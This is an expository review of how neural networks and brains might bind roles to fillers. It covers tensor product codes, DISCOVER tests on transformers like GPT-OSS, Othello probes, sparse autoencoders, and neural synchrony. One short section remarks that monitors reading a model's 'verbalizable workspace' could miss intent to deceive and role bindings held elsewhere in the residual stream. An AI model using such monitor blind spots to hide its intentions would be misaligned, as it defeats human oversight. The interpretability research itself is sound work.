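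Ross Gayler's multiply-add-permute code binds vectors by multiplying them entry by entry, typically with entries of 1 and −1. If agent is (1, −1, 1, −1) and cat is (1, 1, −1, −1), the bound pair is (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying by agent again restores cat, because each entry of agent squared is 1. Entry-by-entry multiplication keeps only the diagonal of the outer product, so it too is a linear transformation of that product.

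Repeated multiplication causes trouble with nested roles, however. If cats are the agent of a clause that is itself an agent, the two agent vectors cancel and leave plain "cat". Gayler's code can prevent this by shuffling the vector's entries in a fixed way (a permutation) between bindings.

Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes use entries of 0 and 1. Binding gives 1 where two entries differ and 0 where they match, which is equivalent to Gayler's multiplication with 0 in place of 1 and 1 in place of −1. To combine several pairs, the code takes the majority value at each entry. This step is not linear, so the result is a linear transformation of a tensor product only before the majority is taken.

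All these codes become noisier as they store more pairs. Pence and colleagues give the interference as proportional to √(N/d), where N is now the number of stored pairs and d the number of entries. After unbinding, most systems compare the noisy result with a clean-up memory, a list of all known vectors, and choose the best match.

Suppose a code of Gayler's type has 1,000 entries, and the system must pick the right word from a list of 10,001. A perfect match scores 1, but random errors shift each word's score. With 10 other pairs in memory, the typical error is 0.1, so the right word scores about 1 and the best of the 10,000 wrong words scores about 0.4. With 100 other pairs, the typical error is 0.32 and the best wrong word scores about 1.2, so the system will usually choose a wrong word.

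Pence and colleagues show that their 128-entry vector would have to hold 1,000 bindings, leaving the signal only about 0.36 times as strong as the noise. They also cite the Welch bound, a mathematical limit implying that no arrangement of the vectors can eliminate crosstalk once the stored items outnumber the dimensions.

Their own design drops unbinding and tests each candidate directly against the stored total, since a clean-up memory has to search a list anyway. Each filler consists of p vectors of d entries, and the memory has dᵖ numbers however deeply the roles are nested. With N stored bindings, the noise is √((N − 1)/dᵖ), so a larger p reduces it. This design allows a direct check of whether cats are the agent, but finding out who the agent is requires trying every word.

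### Whether multiplication destroys independence

Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, raise an objection to multiplication itself. A fuzzy cactus and a fuzzy penguin have something in common, namely that both are fuzzy. In two experiments, people judged things that shared a role to be similar even when they judged the same things dissimilar in isolation. Tensor products do not behave this way. The inner product of two bound pairs is

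(f ⊗ r) · (f′ ⊗ r′) = (f · f′) × (r · r′).

If the vectors for cactus and penguin are at right angles, f · f′ is 0, so the whole product is 0 even though they share the role "fuzzy". Martin and Doumas conclude that multiplication violates the independence of variables and values, and that a neural system that binds this way cannot achieve the compositionality of human thought.

Giving all objects some shared features would not solve the problem. If the vectors for cactus and penguin have a cosine similarity of 0.3, so do the vectors for fuzzy cactus and fuzzy penguin. Binding two fillers to the same role can never raise their similarity, but in the experiments it rose.

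But the similarity of two vectors doesn't determine what a network can do with them. Let the fillers cactus and penguin be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the role fuzzy be (1, 0). Binding each filler to fuzzy gives [1 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 1 0], whose inner product is 0. A unit that sums the first column outputs 1 for both, so the next layer can treat them alike. Unbinding with fuzzy still returns exactly cactus from the first pair and exactly penguin from the second, so in this sense the role and the filler remain independent.

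The calculation also depends on treating "fuzzy" as a role. Smolensky's scheme allows it to be a filler instead, with the phrase represented as fuzzy ⊗ modifier + cactus ⊗ noun. If the roles are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and so are the fillers, this phrase and its counterpart for the penguin share one of their two parts, so their similarity is 0.5.

*Synchronous Firing Variable Binding is a Tensor Product Representation* (Tesar and Smolensky, 1994) extends the scheme to codes that mark a pair by making its units fire at the same moment. The moments are the roles, and "fuzzy" and "cactus" are both fillers. The representations of the two fuzzy things again overlap, although the code is still a tensor product.

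Martin and Doumas therefore have a good argument against combining one choice of roles with the assumption that people judge similarity by comparing whole vectors. They don't show that multiplication prevents a network from using roles and fillers independently. But if a theorist can choose the roles after seeing the data, the theory predicts little about similarity, so a fair test requires choosing the roles in advance.

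### What to expect in a trained network

A trained network is unlikely to keep its bindings in a tidy matrix. McCoy and colleagues therefore look for the form

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where W is a matrix that mixes the cells into a vector of the required length and b is a constant vector. This form includes Plate's and Gayler's ways of binding. It also includes what Wattenberg and Viégas call additive matrix binding, which represents the ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, with one fixed matrix for each position. A good fit would thus support the family without picking out one member.

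The form can fit a network that has no rule for binding. If every noun and every role has its own entry, W can assign an unrelated vector to each combination. The hypothesis is informative only when the filler and role vectors have too few dimensions for this, or when the test includes combinations that were not used in the fit.

The most basic prediction is that the whole is a sum of role-filler parts. "Cats as agent" should contribute the same vector whether the cats chase dogs or mice. It follows that the representations of four sentences should satisfy

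"cats chase dogs" − "cats chase mice" + "owls chase mice" = "owls chase dogs".

Smolensky derived the same equation for strings of two letters and treated it as a limitation on memory. Because the four vectors are not independent, a linear unit can't respond to "cats chase dogs" and "owls chase mice" while ignoring the other two sentences. A task that depends on which agent is paired with which patient therefore needs a nonlinear step. If the equation failed badly in a trained network, the network might already have applied such a step and encoded some pairings separately.

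Even if a representation is the sum of its parts, those parts may be stored in separate slots. *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* (2021) makes this point about earlier brain data on agents and patients. To look for more than separate slots, it estimates patterns for both roles within each region. If a region carries only one role, modelling the other should not improve the prediction.

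The code also makes the earlier prediction about separate edits precise. With owl as (2, 2), subtracting cat ⊗ agent from the first matrix and adding owl ⊗ agent turns [1 3; 2 1] into [2 3; 2 1], the code for "owls chase dogs". If a language model produced nonsense from a vector edited this way, that would count against the hypothesis, even if the original vectors fitted it well.

The same rule should hold for unseen pairs. If a researcher estimates the owl vector only from sentences with owls as patients, and the agent vector only from other animals, the product of the two should match the network's representation of owls as agents.

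Finally, errors should increase as roles become more similar or more numerous, and the pattern of errors may show which binding scheme in this family a network uses. If the agent and instrument roles overlap in a full tensor product and the network unbinds with the role vectors themselves, wrong answers about the agent should tend to name the instrument. In a heavily compressed code with random roles, wrong answers should come from anywhere in the vocabulary. A network that has learned the dual vectors should make few errors of either kind until it runs out of independent roles or until the noise in its activations, which longer dual vectors magnify, becomes large enough to cause errors.

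## Tests for role-filler products inside transformers

McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER to test whether a network's vectors follow the formula W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b. They replace the network's own vectors with the formula's output and check whether the network behaves as before. They apply the method both to small networks that rearrange letters and to large language models.

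### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

The simplest case is a network that reverses lists, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. An encoder turns the list into one vector, and a decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone. The vector therefore has to contain both the letters and their order. DISCOVER has four steps.

1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that gives each letter a role.
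2. Set up the formula with adjustable numbers for the letter vectors, the role vectors, W and b.
3. Adjust these numbers until the formula's vector for each list is as close as possible to the encoder's, as measured by the average squared difference.
4. Give the decoder the formula's vectors for new lists, and count how often it writes the whole reversed list correctly.

The decoder learned its task from the encoder's vectors and gets no further training, so it can succeed only if the formula has captured the information the decoder uses. The table gives the role of each letter in the list Q M Z C under five schemes.

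| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | first and fourth from last | second and third from last | third and second from last | fourth and last |
| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end |
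| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

The bag-of-words scheme is a control. Because every letter has the same role, the formula reduces to a plain sum and loses the order.

McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the list-reversing network from different random starting values. With bidirectional roles, the formula's vectors led to the right output at least 99.98 per cent of the time in every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did badly, which makes sense because the decoder has to output the last letter first. The formula can evidently fail even with a sensible choice of roles, so its successes are informative.

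They then repeated the test with three tasks (copying, reversing, and alternating letters from the two ends of the list) and four kinds of network. One was a transformer whose decoder could read only the vector at the first position, which forced the network to combine the letters in one vector. An ordinary transformer keeps a vector for each letter and may never need to do this. Bidirectional roles gave an average accuracy above 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and network, and 97.3 per cent for the restricted transformer on reversal. The bag-of-words control failed on all three tasks. It did reasonably well only when they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter.

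The neighbours scheme always did worse than the bidirectional scheme, even though it has 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme has only 21, so having more roles does not explain these results. But bidirectional roles include all the information in both one-way schemes. If a network stored only left-to-right positions, the bidirectional formula would fit it just as well. A good fit therefore shows that the formula contains enough information, but the network may not contain all of it.

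### Whole sentences at the full stop

A language model also keeps a vector for each token, so it doesn't have to compress a sentence into a single vector, though it may do so anyway. McCoy and colleagues looked for such a summary at the full stop, the first position that can attend to the whole sentence. They examined five layers in each of seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

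To establish that the summary existed, they first trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the preceding text, word for word, from the full stop's vector. It made no mistakes at any layer for sentences like "The spy helped the poet". Its accuracy was typically above 85 per cent for lists of three to five nouns, and above 50 per cent for longer sentences, such as those with two clauses or a passive verb.

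Then they gave this reconstructor the formula's vectors. With subject, verb and object as roles, it still made no mistakes on the short sentences. For the lists, bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real vectors. Using the previous noun as each noun's role worked substantially worse, even though that scheme had 301 roles and the bidirectional scheme had only 12.

For the longer sentences, roles based on grammar, such as "subject of the main verb", fitted clearly worse than bidirectional positions, although earlier research had found plenty of grammatical information in language models. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the cause was their reconstructor, which had to write out the words in order. They trained new reconstructors to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead, but bidirectional roles still fitted better. They concluded that the full stop mainly stores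 the sequence of words, from which a reconstructor can derive the grammar.

Part of the explanation may be that a bidirectional position also reveals the sentence's length. When the sentences come from a few templates, much of the grammar can be inferred from length and position together. It may also matter that the text didn't require a grammatical analysis. When GPT-OSS was instructed to turn a sentence into the passive, grammatical roles fitted its vectors better than positions did, though that test covered all the tokens of the sentence. Fitting only the full stop, with and without such an instruction, would help separate these explanations.

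### Whether the structure is only approximate

On the longer sentences, at the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the reconstructor got 71 per cent right from the real vectors and 96 per cent from the formula's imitations, although it had been trained on the real ones. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors follow the role-filler structure imperfectly. The reconstructor learned to rely on this structure, so it does better when the formula supplies a clean version. They take this as support for Smolensky's limitivism, the view that a symbolic account of a network is approximately true.

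Removing noise can be enough to produce such a result. Suppose a network represents "the cats are the agent" as +1 and "the dogs are the agent" as −1, but other influences add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A decoder that checks only the sign will be right 84 per cent of the time. Given the averages, +1 and −1, it will always be right. The formula also starts from the sentence itself, so it can restore a word that the model's vector has partly lost. The higher score is therefore good evidence that the reconstructor depends on what the formula captures, but it doesn't show what the rest of the vector is.

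Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted the formula to three language models' activations at the full stops of sentences with a single pattern, such as "the actor will see the chef". It accounted for 64 to 74 per cent of the variance. The remainder is probably not noise, because the sentences differ only in subject, verb and object, and a model's activations depend only on its text. The formula also had enough dimensions to give every word in every role its own vector. Unless the fitting procedure missed the best solution, the remainder must therefore depend on combinations of words, such as "actor" as subject with "chef" as object.

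"Approximately symbolic" therefore seems a fair description if it means a sum of role-filler parts plus something that depends on how the parts combine. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether such departures from symbolic structure are a defect or give networks abilities that purely symbolic systems lack.

### GPT-OSS on six tasks

McCoy and colleagues trained the reconstructor themselves, so its success doesn't show that a language model uses the structure at its full stops. They therefore examined GPT-OSS's behaviour on six tasks.

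| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Running code | Apply a function that adds Q at the front to the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive voice | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The spies helped the poet. | The spies help the poet. |
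| Questions | The spy would help the poet. | Would the spy help the poet? |

They replaced the vectors of every token that could vary between prompts, at all 25 layers, and let the model answer from the replacements. The roles that worked best were based on the assumption that each token's vector represents the earlier tokens as well as the token itself. They were also based on the assumption that an earlier word's role depends on both its own place in the structure and the place of the token where the model stores it. In "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" should therefore affect the vector for "poet" differently from the vector for "spy".

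With these roles, GPT-OSS was almost as accurate as with its own vectors. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each token represented only itself did worse, so the vectors seem to combine several role-filler pairs.

Removing the departures from the formula changed GPT-OSS's accuracy on syllogisms, where it normally gets about a quarter wrong, by no more than the same 2.36 points. If the departures were only noise that made words harder to read, removing them might have helped. The result is weak evidence against that explanation, because the model may read the premises perfectly well and then reason badly.

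A more serious worry is that the researchers wrote the rules that assign the roles, so the formula starts with an analysis that the model has to work out for itself. For arithmetic, a number's role records its position, whether it is negative and which operators have come before it. For code, a role might be "second element of the list y". Fitting limits this advantage, because the formula can learn different vectors for two roles only if the network's own vectors differ on average. But the formula can still make a faint distinction more reliable than it is in the network. The best scheme also had the most roles in five of the six tasks, although the letter experiments suggest that extra roles don't guarantee a better fit.

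The obvious remedy is to let the method find its own roles. McCoy and colleagues point out that Soulos and others did this successfully in 2020 for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. McCoy's team chose roles by hand because they wanted to study how networks encode structure when researchers already have a good idea of what that structure is.

### Editing one part at a time

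The researchers could use the formula to calculate an edit in advance. To change the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, they subtracted the fitted vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role. They did this at every layer and at every token that should contain the number, including later tokens. This should change the model's answer from −14 to −34.

McCoy and colleagues tested 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average.

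| Edit | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a sum | 97.8 |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8 |
| Change an element of a list in code | 99 |
| Change which list a function is applied to | 96 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8 |

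All but one of these beat the average, so some of the remaining kinds must have done noticeably worse. Even so, the result strongly supports the prediction that a model's representation has parts researchers can edit separately.

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the token concerned, leaving later tokens unchanged. Changing a word or number still worked almost as well as before, but changing its role worked much less well. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word's own position and to spread information about its place in the structure over several tokens.

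GPT-OSS supplies position by rotating queries and keys, not by adding position vectors to its residual stream, so the model must compute any position information found there. To test whether the role edits changed more than word order, the researchers compared edits that respected the sentence's grammar with edits that respected only the order. The grammatical edits worked in at least 94 per cent of the reported cases for passives. When the modifier was a prepositional phrase, order-only edits worked at most 7 per cent of the time. The difference was less clear with relative clauses, where order-only edits worked 53 per cent of the time in one condition.

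The sentence tasks never repeated a noun, verb or adjective within a sentence, so these edits don't test phrases like "the little star beside the big star". The letter lists allowed repeats and syllogisms require them, but those experiments didn't include the equivalent of changing one star's size while leaving the other alone.

### Combinations left out of the fit

Successful edits don't yet show whether a transformer binds by a rule or uses a long list of separate codes. The formula can fit either, and subtracting one code and adding another would work in both cases.

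To tell the two apart, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out of the fitting data. In the letter experiments, for example, they left out C in third place. The formula can predict the code for that combination from its vectors for C and for third place only if the network follows a rule.

Suppose a method is fitted to lists that never have A in first place, C in third or D in fourth, and is then tested on the list A M C D Q W. If it has learned only a separate code for each combination of letter and position, it can place M, Q and W correctly. At best, it can also identify A, C and D as the remaining letters, but it has to guess which of their six possible orders is right. With n unfamiliar combinations, the chance of guessing correctly is 1/n!, which is 100 per cent for one, 50 per cent for two and about 4 per cent for four. The test is therefore informative only when a list has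 several unfamiliar combinations.

With larger numbers of them, the formula scored well above this baseline for every network except the ordinary transformer that alternated letters from the two ends of a list, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. The test also correctly classified hand-built networks with and without a binding rule. The trained networks had already encountered the withheld combinations, so the test measures how they encode familiar combinations, not how well they handle new ones.

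The failure on arithmetic has at least two possible explanations. GPT-OSS may learn a separate code for each digit in each position, which is feasible for ten digits but would be difficult for every noun. Or it may start calculating before it reaches the end of the problem, so that its vectors contain partial results such as the product of 3 and −4, which is not a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Edits to numbers still succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time in the same task, which confirms that a successful edit is not enough to establish a rule.

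Even where the formula generalises, it doesn't show which role-filler code in the family a network uses. This isn't a problem for McCoy and colleagues, whose claim covers only what the codes in the family have in common. A good fit also doesn't show how a transformer produces the code. Transformers don't normally have a step that takes the tensor product of two vectors, and nobody claims that they compute one. They could get the same result if one attention head applied a fixed matrix to agents and another applied a different matrix to patients. Checking this would require tracing the heads that write the code, because the fit uses only the finished vectors.

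### A tensor product probe for a board game

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from records of 20 million games, with no information about the board except the names of the squares. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes could read the state of the board from the model's activations, as long as the probes classified each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

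This takes 192 probe directions, one for each of three possible contents (current player, opponent or empty) of each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions share parts. Their probe turns an activation vector into a matrix B and scores each possibility as

score(square, contents) = r · (B f),

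where r is a vector for the square and f a vector for its contents. The same three contents vectors serve all 64 squares.

With 52 numbers for each square and two for each kind of contents, this probe was 99 per cent accurate, the same as the linear probes, and had 56,582 parameters to their 98,304. Most of that reduction is possible whatever the model's board representation is like. A probe picks the highest of three scores, so only the differences between scores matter, and two directions per square are enough to represent those. This alone brings the number of parameters down to about 65,500. Only the further reduction, from 64 dimensions for the squares to 52, can be evidence of shared structure.

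Lee and colleagues checked whether any compression would have done as well. They used truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method, to compress the trained linear probes to about as many parameters as the tensor product probe, and accuracy fell to 85 per cent. But that method preserves the probes' weights as closely as possible, whereas they had trained the tensor product probe directly to read the board. A compressed linear probe trained for the same purpose might have done better.

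Multiplying out a square vector and a contents vector gives an ordinary direction in the model's activation space. These directions closely matched the linear probes that the researchers had trained independently. A match is guaranteed when the square vectors have 64 dimensions, because the tensor product probe can then rewrite the linear probes in its own form. The match was still close with 56 dimensions, which are too few for that rewriting. In this sense the linear directions are projections of a more structured description.

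The best evidence that this structure comes from the model is the arrangement of the square vectors. About 60 per cent of each square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random codes for real board positions, distance explained 24 per cent, so the game and the design of the probe account for only part of the pattern.

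Lee and colleagues also edited the board in the model's activations, for example by giving one of the current player's discs to the opponent. The model's predicted moves then matched the legal moves for the altered board with almost no errors, though the researchers searched for the best edit strength in each test position. Edits based on linear probes worked as well, so the results confirm that the model uses its representation of the board but not that this representation is a product. The researchers don't claim that OthelloGPT itself uses tensor products.

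### Other interpretability methods as views of one code

If activations consist of role-filler products, several standard methods for studying language models should work for the same reason. Zhang and McCoy tried to show this by deriving the methods from a single fit of the formula.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. If the vectors use a product code, it might list "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object" as separate features and so hide that they share the part representing "doctor". Zhang and McCoy built autoencoders directly from their fits, with one feature for each of 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs. Without further training, these autoencoders accounted for between 92 and 99 per cent of the variance in six models. A feature was also nearly always more active in sentences with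 its word in the right role than in other sentences.

For Qwen3-8B, the formula alone explained 71 per cent of the variance, while the autoencoder built from it explained 99 per cent. The formula treats each word as fully present or absent, but the autoencoder can vary the strength of each feature. Most of what the formula missed therefore lies along directions it already contains, at strengths that change from sentence to sentence. This fits the earlier suspicion that the missing part depends on how the words combine.

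The same fit can also provide linear probes, which undo W and then unbind the role. Most of these derived probes were nearly as accurate as trained ones. But for the subject of a sentence in the embedding model ModernBERT, the derived probe was 90 per cent accurate and the trained one 99 per cent.

Activation patching means copying a vector from one run of a model into another. For example, after "the actor will see the student", a model should complete "the student will be seen by the" with "actor". Copying in the right vector from a run with "linguist" in place of "actor" makes the model answer "linguist". Zhang and McCoy calculated the change from their fits instead of copying it. Across layers and token positions in three models, the effects of the calculated and copied patches correlated at 0.9998 or higher.

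Replacing one subject with another requires only that the vector be a sum of parts. A separate code for every noun in every position would pass the same test, and the autoencoders and probes would work with it too. The evidence for shared parts again comes from a test with withheld combinations, which Zhang and McCoy ran on a small scale and the formula passed.

*Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini and colleagues, 2025) also uses this family of codes, decoding language-model activations with a vector symbolic architecture. McCoy and colleagues group it with the Othello probe because both read role-filler information out of a vector, whereas DISCOVER rebuilds the vector. Rebuilding is a harder test of whether the whole vector has role-filler structure, because a readout can succeed using only a small part of it.

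### Roles and the part of the vector that reads as words

One small part of the residual stream can be read as words. Gurnee and colleagues identified this part in 2026. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word. They call the few directions that best match an activation its verbalizable workspace. Some researchers hope to monitor models by reading the words for these directions before the model answers. But the words could be the same whether the model intends to trick the user or the user intends to trick the model.

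Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the workspace also contains roles. They wrote sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied who acted, who came first and the sentence structure, so that word order alone would not identify the agent. They then trained linear probes on the vector at the end of each sentence to tell whether a given person was the agent or the patient (the one acted on). Chance accuracy was 50 per cent.

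| Source of the probe's input | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Residual stream without the workspace | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Random part of the same size | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| Workspace | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

The random part controls for size, since the workspace has only 16 dimensions here and the full stream has thousands. The workspace did slightly worse than a random part of the same size, so its size alone does not explain its poor result. More flexible probes, including one that could multiply pairs of entries, did not close the gap, and neither did other layers or probe settings.

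These results are compatible with DISCOVER, which rebuilds the whole vector. A model could store "doctor" and "agent" as a product in the residual stream while the workspace holds only "doctor". A monitor that reads the workspace would then miss that the model represents the doctor as the agent.

Dawlah and colleagues also trained probes on some pairs of people and tested them on another pair. At the end of the sentence, even the probe on the full residual stream was right only 28 per cent of the time. A product code would explain part of this. Swapping the doctor and the nurse changes the code for the sentence by

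(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient).

The first factor is different for a driver and a passenger, and if the two first factors are unrelated, learning one change does not help a probe detect the other. Accuracy should then be near 50 per cent, not far below it. Because the same reversal appeared in every part of the vector, Dawlah and colleagues attribute it to the probe's set-up. At the token for the person, where the probe needs to read only one role, accuracy on new pairs was 59 to 64 per cent for the full stream and 51 to 52 per cent for the workspace. The evidence for a role code that is the same for everyone is therefore much weaker here than it appears from the near-perfect figures in the table.

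Being able to read a role from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, so the researchers also pushed activations along directions that affect how a model answers questions about roles. In Gemma-3-12B, this made the model more or less likely to name a person as the agent, depending on the direction of the push. If the push had changed the binding itself, its effect should have depended on the role the person already had in the sentence. But the effect depended on that role no more than the effect of a push along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. A separate check of the editing method, which swapped one person's workspace component for another's, had almost no effect in any of the three models, so the edits may have been too weak to change the binding.

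The last experiment removed the ten most active workspace directions at one layer. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing them at the person's token cut accuracy on questions about roles from 99 to 74 per cent. Accuracy on questions about which person matched a professional description stayed at 92 per cent. Removing ten random directions did little harm. The result held for three versions of the workspace. In that model, something in the workspace contributes to binding even though a probe can't decode the role from it.

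Qwen3.6-27B showed no such damage. Dawlah and colleagues say the same of Gemma-3-12B, but that result is unclear. Its accuracy on roles fell from 88 to 74 per cent, but its accuracy on the professional descriptions also fell, so the comparison did not meet their own conditions for drawing a conclusion. Gemma-3-27B-IT is the only one of the three models with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), and it is larger than the other Gemma model. Either difference could explain the damage. Removing the same directions from the version of Gemma-3-27B without instruction tuning would help to decide between them.

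## Binding by timing

Role-filler products put all the bindings of a sentence into one vector at one moment. In 1981 von der Malsburg proposed spreading bindings over time, so that neurons for features of one object fire together and neurons for features of another object fire together at a slightly different moment. A neuron's firing rate shows how strongly its feature is present, and its timing relative to other neurons shows which object the feature belongs to.

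Von der Malsburg also wanted timing to change what the network does, so he suggested that synapses, the connections between neurons, switch rapidly between conducting and not conducting depending on how well the signals are correlated. Peter Milner had proposed a related idea in 1974, as *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* recounts. He thought neighbouring cells might synchronise each other, and differences in timing could then steer signals from different objects into different paths.

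### Two objects in one cycle

Suppose that neurons fire 40 times a second, so one cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, and that neurons representing one object fire at a different point in the cycle from those representing another.

| Scene | 0 ms | 12.5 ms | 25 ms | 37.5 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | red, square | blue, circle | red, square | blue, circle |
| Blue square, red circle | blue, square | red, circle | blue, square | red, circle |

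All four neurons fire once per cycle in both scenes, so counting spikes over a second would not distinguish them. The scenes differ only in which neurons fire together. With the vectors from the first example, the network would hold (3, 3, 1) for the red square at one moment and (0, 2, 3) for the blue circle at the next, and never add them into the ambiguous (3, 5, 4). This is why Tesar and Smolensky could treat synchrony as a tensor product whose roles are moments in time.

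Binding by timing also works for "the little star beside the big star", because the unit for "star" can fire twice per cycle, once with "little" and once with "big".

### Recordings from visual cortex

Gray and Singer (1989) found that neurons at many sites in the visual cortex of cats responded to a visual stimulus with clusters of spikes about 25 ms apart, a rhythm of roughly 40 cycles per second (40 Hz), in the gamma range. In the same year, Gray, Singer and colleagues compared pairs of sites about 7 mm apart in anaesthetised cats. The spikes at the two sites were most strongly correlated when one long bar of light crossed both receptive fields (the parts of the image the neurons respond to). The correlation was weaker for two separate bars moving in the same direction, and weakest for two bars moving in opposite directions.

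The timing hypothesis predicted this result, and Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, thought it had done more than any other finding to make the hypothesis popular. But they found it unconvincing for three reasons. The 1989 report showed only two such cases. A long bar also stimulates the neurons between the two sites, which might strengthen the correlation whether or not anything is being grouped. And many real objects have edges that differ in orientation or motion, conditions under which the correlation was weak or absent.

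Singer's laboratory later found correlated firing in awake monkeys, showing that it did not depend on anaesthesia. Fries and colleagues (1997) showed a different image to each eye of cats with a squint. Correlations were stronger for the eye whose image was expected to dominate perception. But they had determined which eye dominated in separate sessions with different viewing conditions, so the link to what the cats saw at the time was indirect.

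Laboratories also disagreed about how common the rhythm was. Singer's group and some others found it in about half of their recordings, while most laboratories found it at 2 to 5 per cent of sites.

### Whether synchrony could serve as a code

Shadlen and Movshon mainly objected that synchrony could signal a binding but does not explain how the brain computes it. In a picture of overlapping arrows, two edges may line up and share a colour although they belong to different arrows. The brain has to work out which edges belong together, probably in higher visual areas that represent surfaces and objects. If those areas already represent which edges belong together, it isn't clear why they should send that information back to early visual cortex as a pattern of timing, and the feedback connections looked too coarse to deliver it to the right neurons.

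They also doubted that other neurons could detect the signal. A neuron with ten inputs, each firing at random ten times a second, would receive four spikes within 5 ms only about once a second by chance, so such a coincidence would be informative. But a neuron in the cortex has thousands of inputs and receives several hundred excitatory spikes for every spike it emits. If it fires 20 times a second and receives 300 spikes for each one it emits, about 30 arrive in any 5 ms, so almost every spike is "synchronous" with others. And a neuron that did respond only when "red" and "square" fired together would be a unit for red squares, which timing was meant to make unnecessary.

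The theory of coupled oscillators provides a partial reply to the first objection. Karimian, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli*, describe each group of neurons by its phase θ, its place in the cycle, which changes according to the Kuramoto model:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (1/N) Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ).

Here ωᵢ is group i's own speed, N is the number of groups and Kᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between groups i and j. A group that is slightly behind its neighbours speeds up, and one that is ahead slows down.

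Their model sets the frequency at 25 Hz plus a quarter of the local contrast in per cent. Two patches with contrasts of 40 and 60 per cent would run at 35 and 40 Hz, a difference of 31.4 radians per second. If only these two patches interact and K is 40, they lock about 52 degrees, or 4 ms, apart. If K is 20, they never lock. Nearby patches have stronger connections, so only patches that are close together and similar in contrast synchronise. Here the oscillators do compute the grouping, but they use only similarity and distance, so they would still join the wrong edges in the picture of the arrows.

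### The evidence after 1999

Shadlen and Movshon proposed a test in which a monkey reports which parts of a display belong together while experimenters record from neurons that respond to those parts. Pieter Roelfsema, who had worked on synchrony with Singer in the 1990s, took part in similar experiments. Monkeys saw two curves and had to find the end of the one connected to the point they were looking at. Roelfsema (2023) reports in *Solving the binding problem* that neurons in the primary visual cortex showed no gamma synchrony during the task. There was a weak correlation of about 0.01 on a slower timescale, but it was as strong for neurons responding to different curves as for neurons responding to the same curve, and it was absent in one monkey that could still do the task.

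Palanca and DeAngelis (2005), in *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping*, got a similar result from an area of visual cortex that responds to motion. They used partly hidden objects and a wider range of neuron pairs than earlier studies, and found that synchrony depended little on whether features belonged together. Some of the behavioural evidence for binding by timing was that people can group parts of a display that change at the same time. Farid and Adelson (2001) argued that well-known mechanisms of early vision were enough to explain this.

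Distance is another problem, because gamma synchrony fades to nothing within a few millimetres of cortex, while neurons that respond to the head and legs of one giraffe may be centimetres apart. Synchrony also doesn't seem to give spikes much extra influence, at least in mice. Histed and Maunsell used light to make neurons in the visual cortex fire either within 3 ms or over 100 ms, and the mice detected both equally well when the number of spikes was the same.

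The recording that comes closest to showing two objects at two phases is from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two items. Siegel and colleagues found that the signals for the two items peaked about 5 ms apart in the gamma cycle. But decoding accuracy for an item was only about 7 per cent better at the best phase than at the worst, so a neuron that received input at just one moment in the cycle would still get information about both items.

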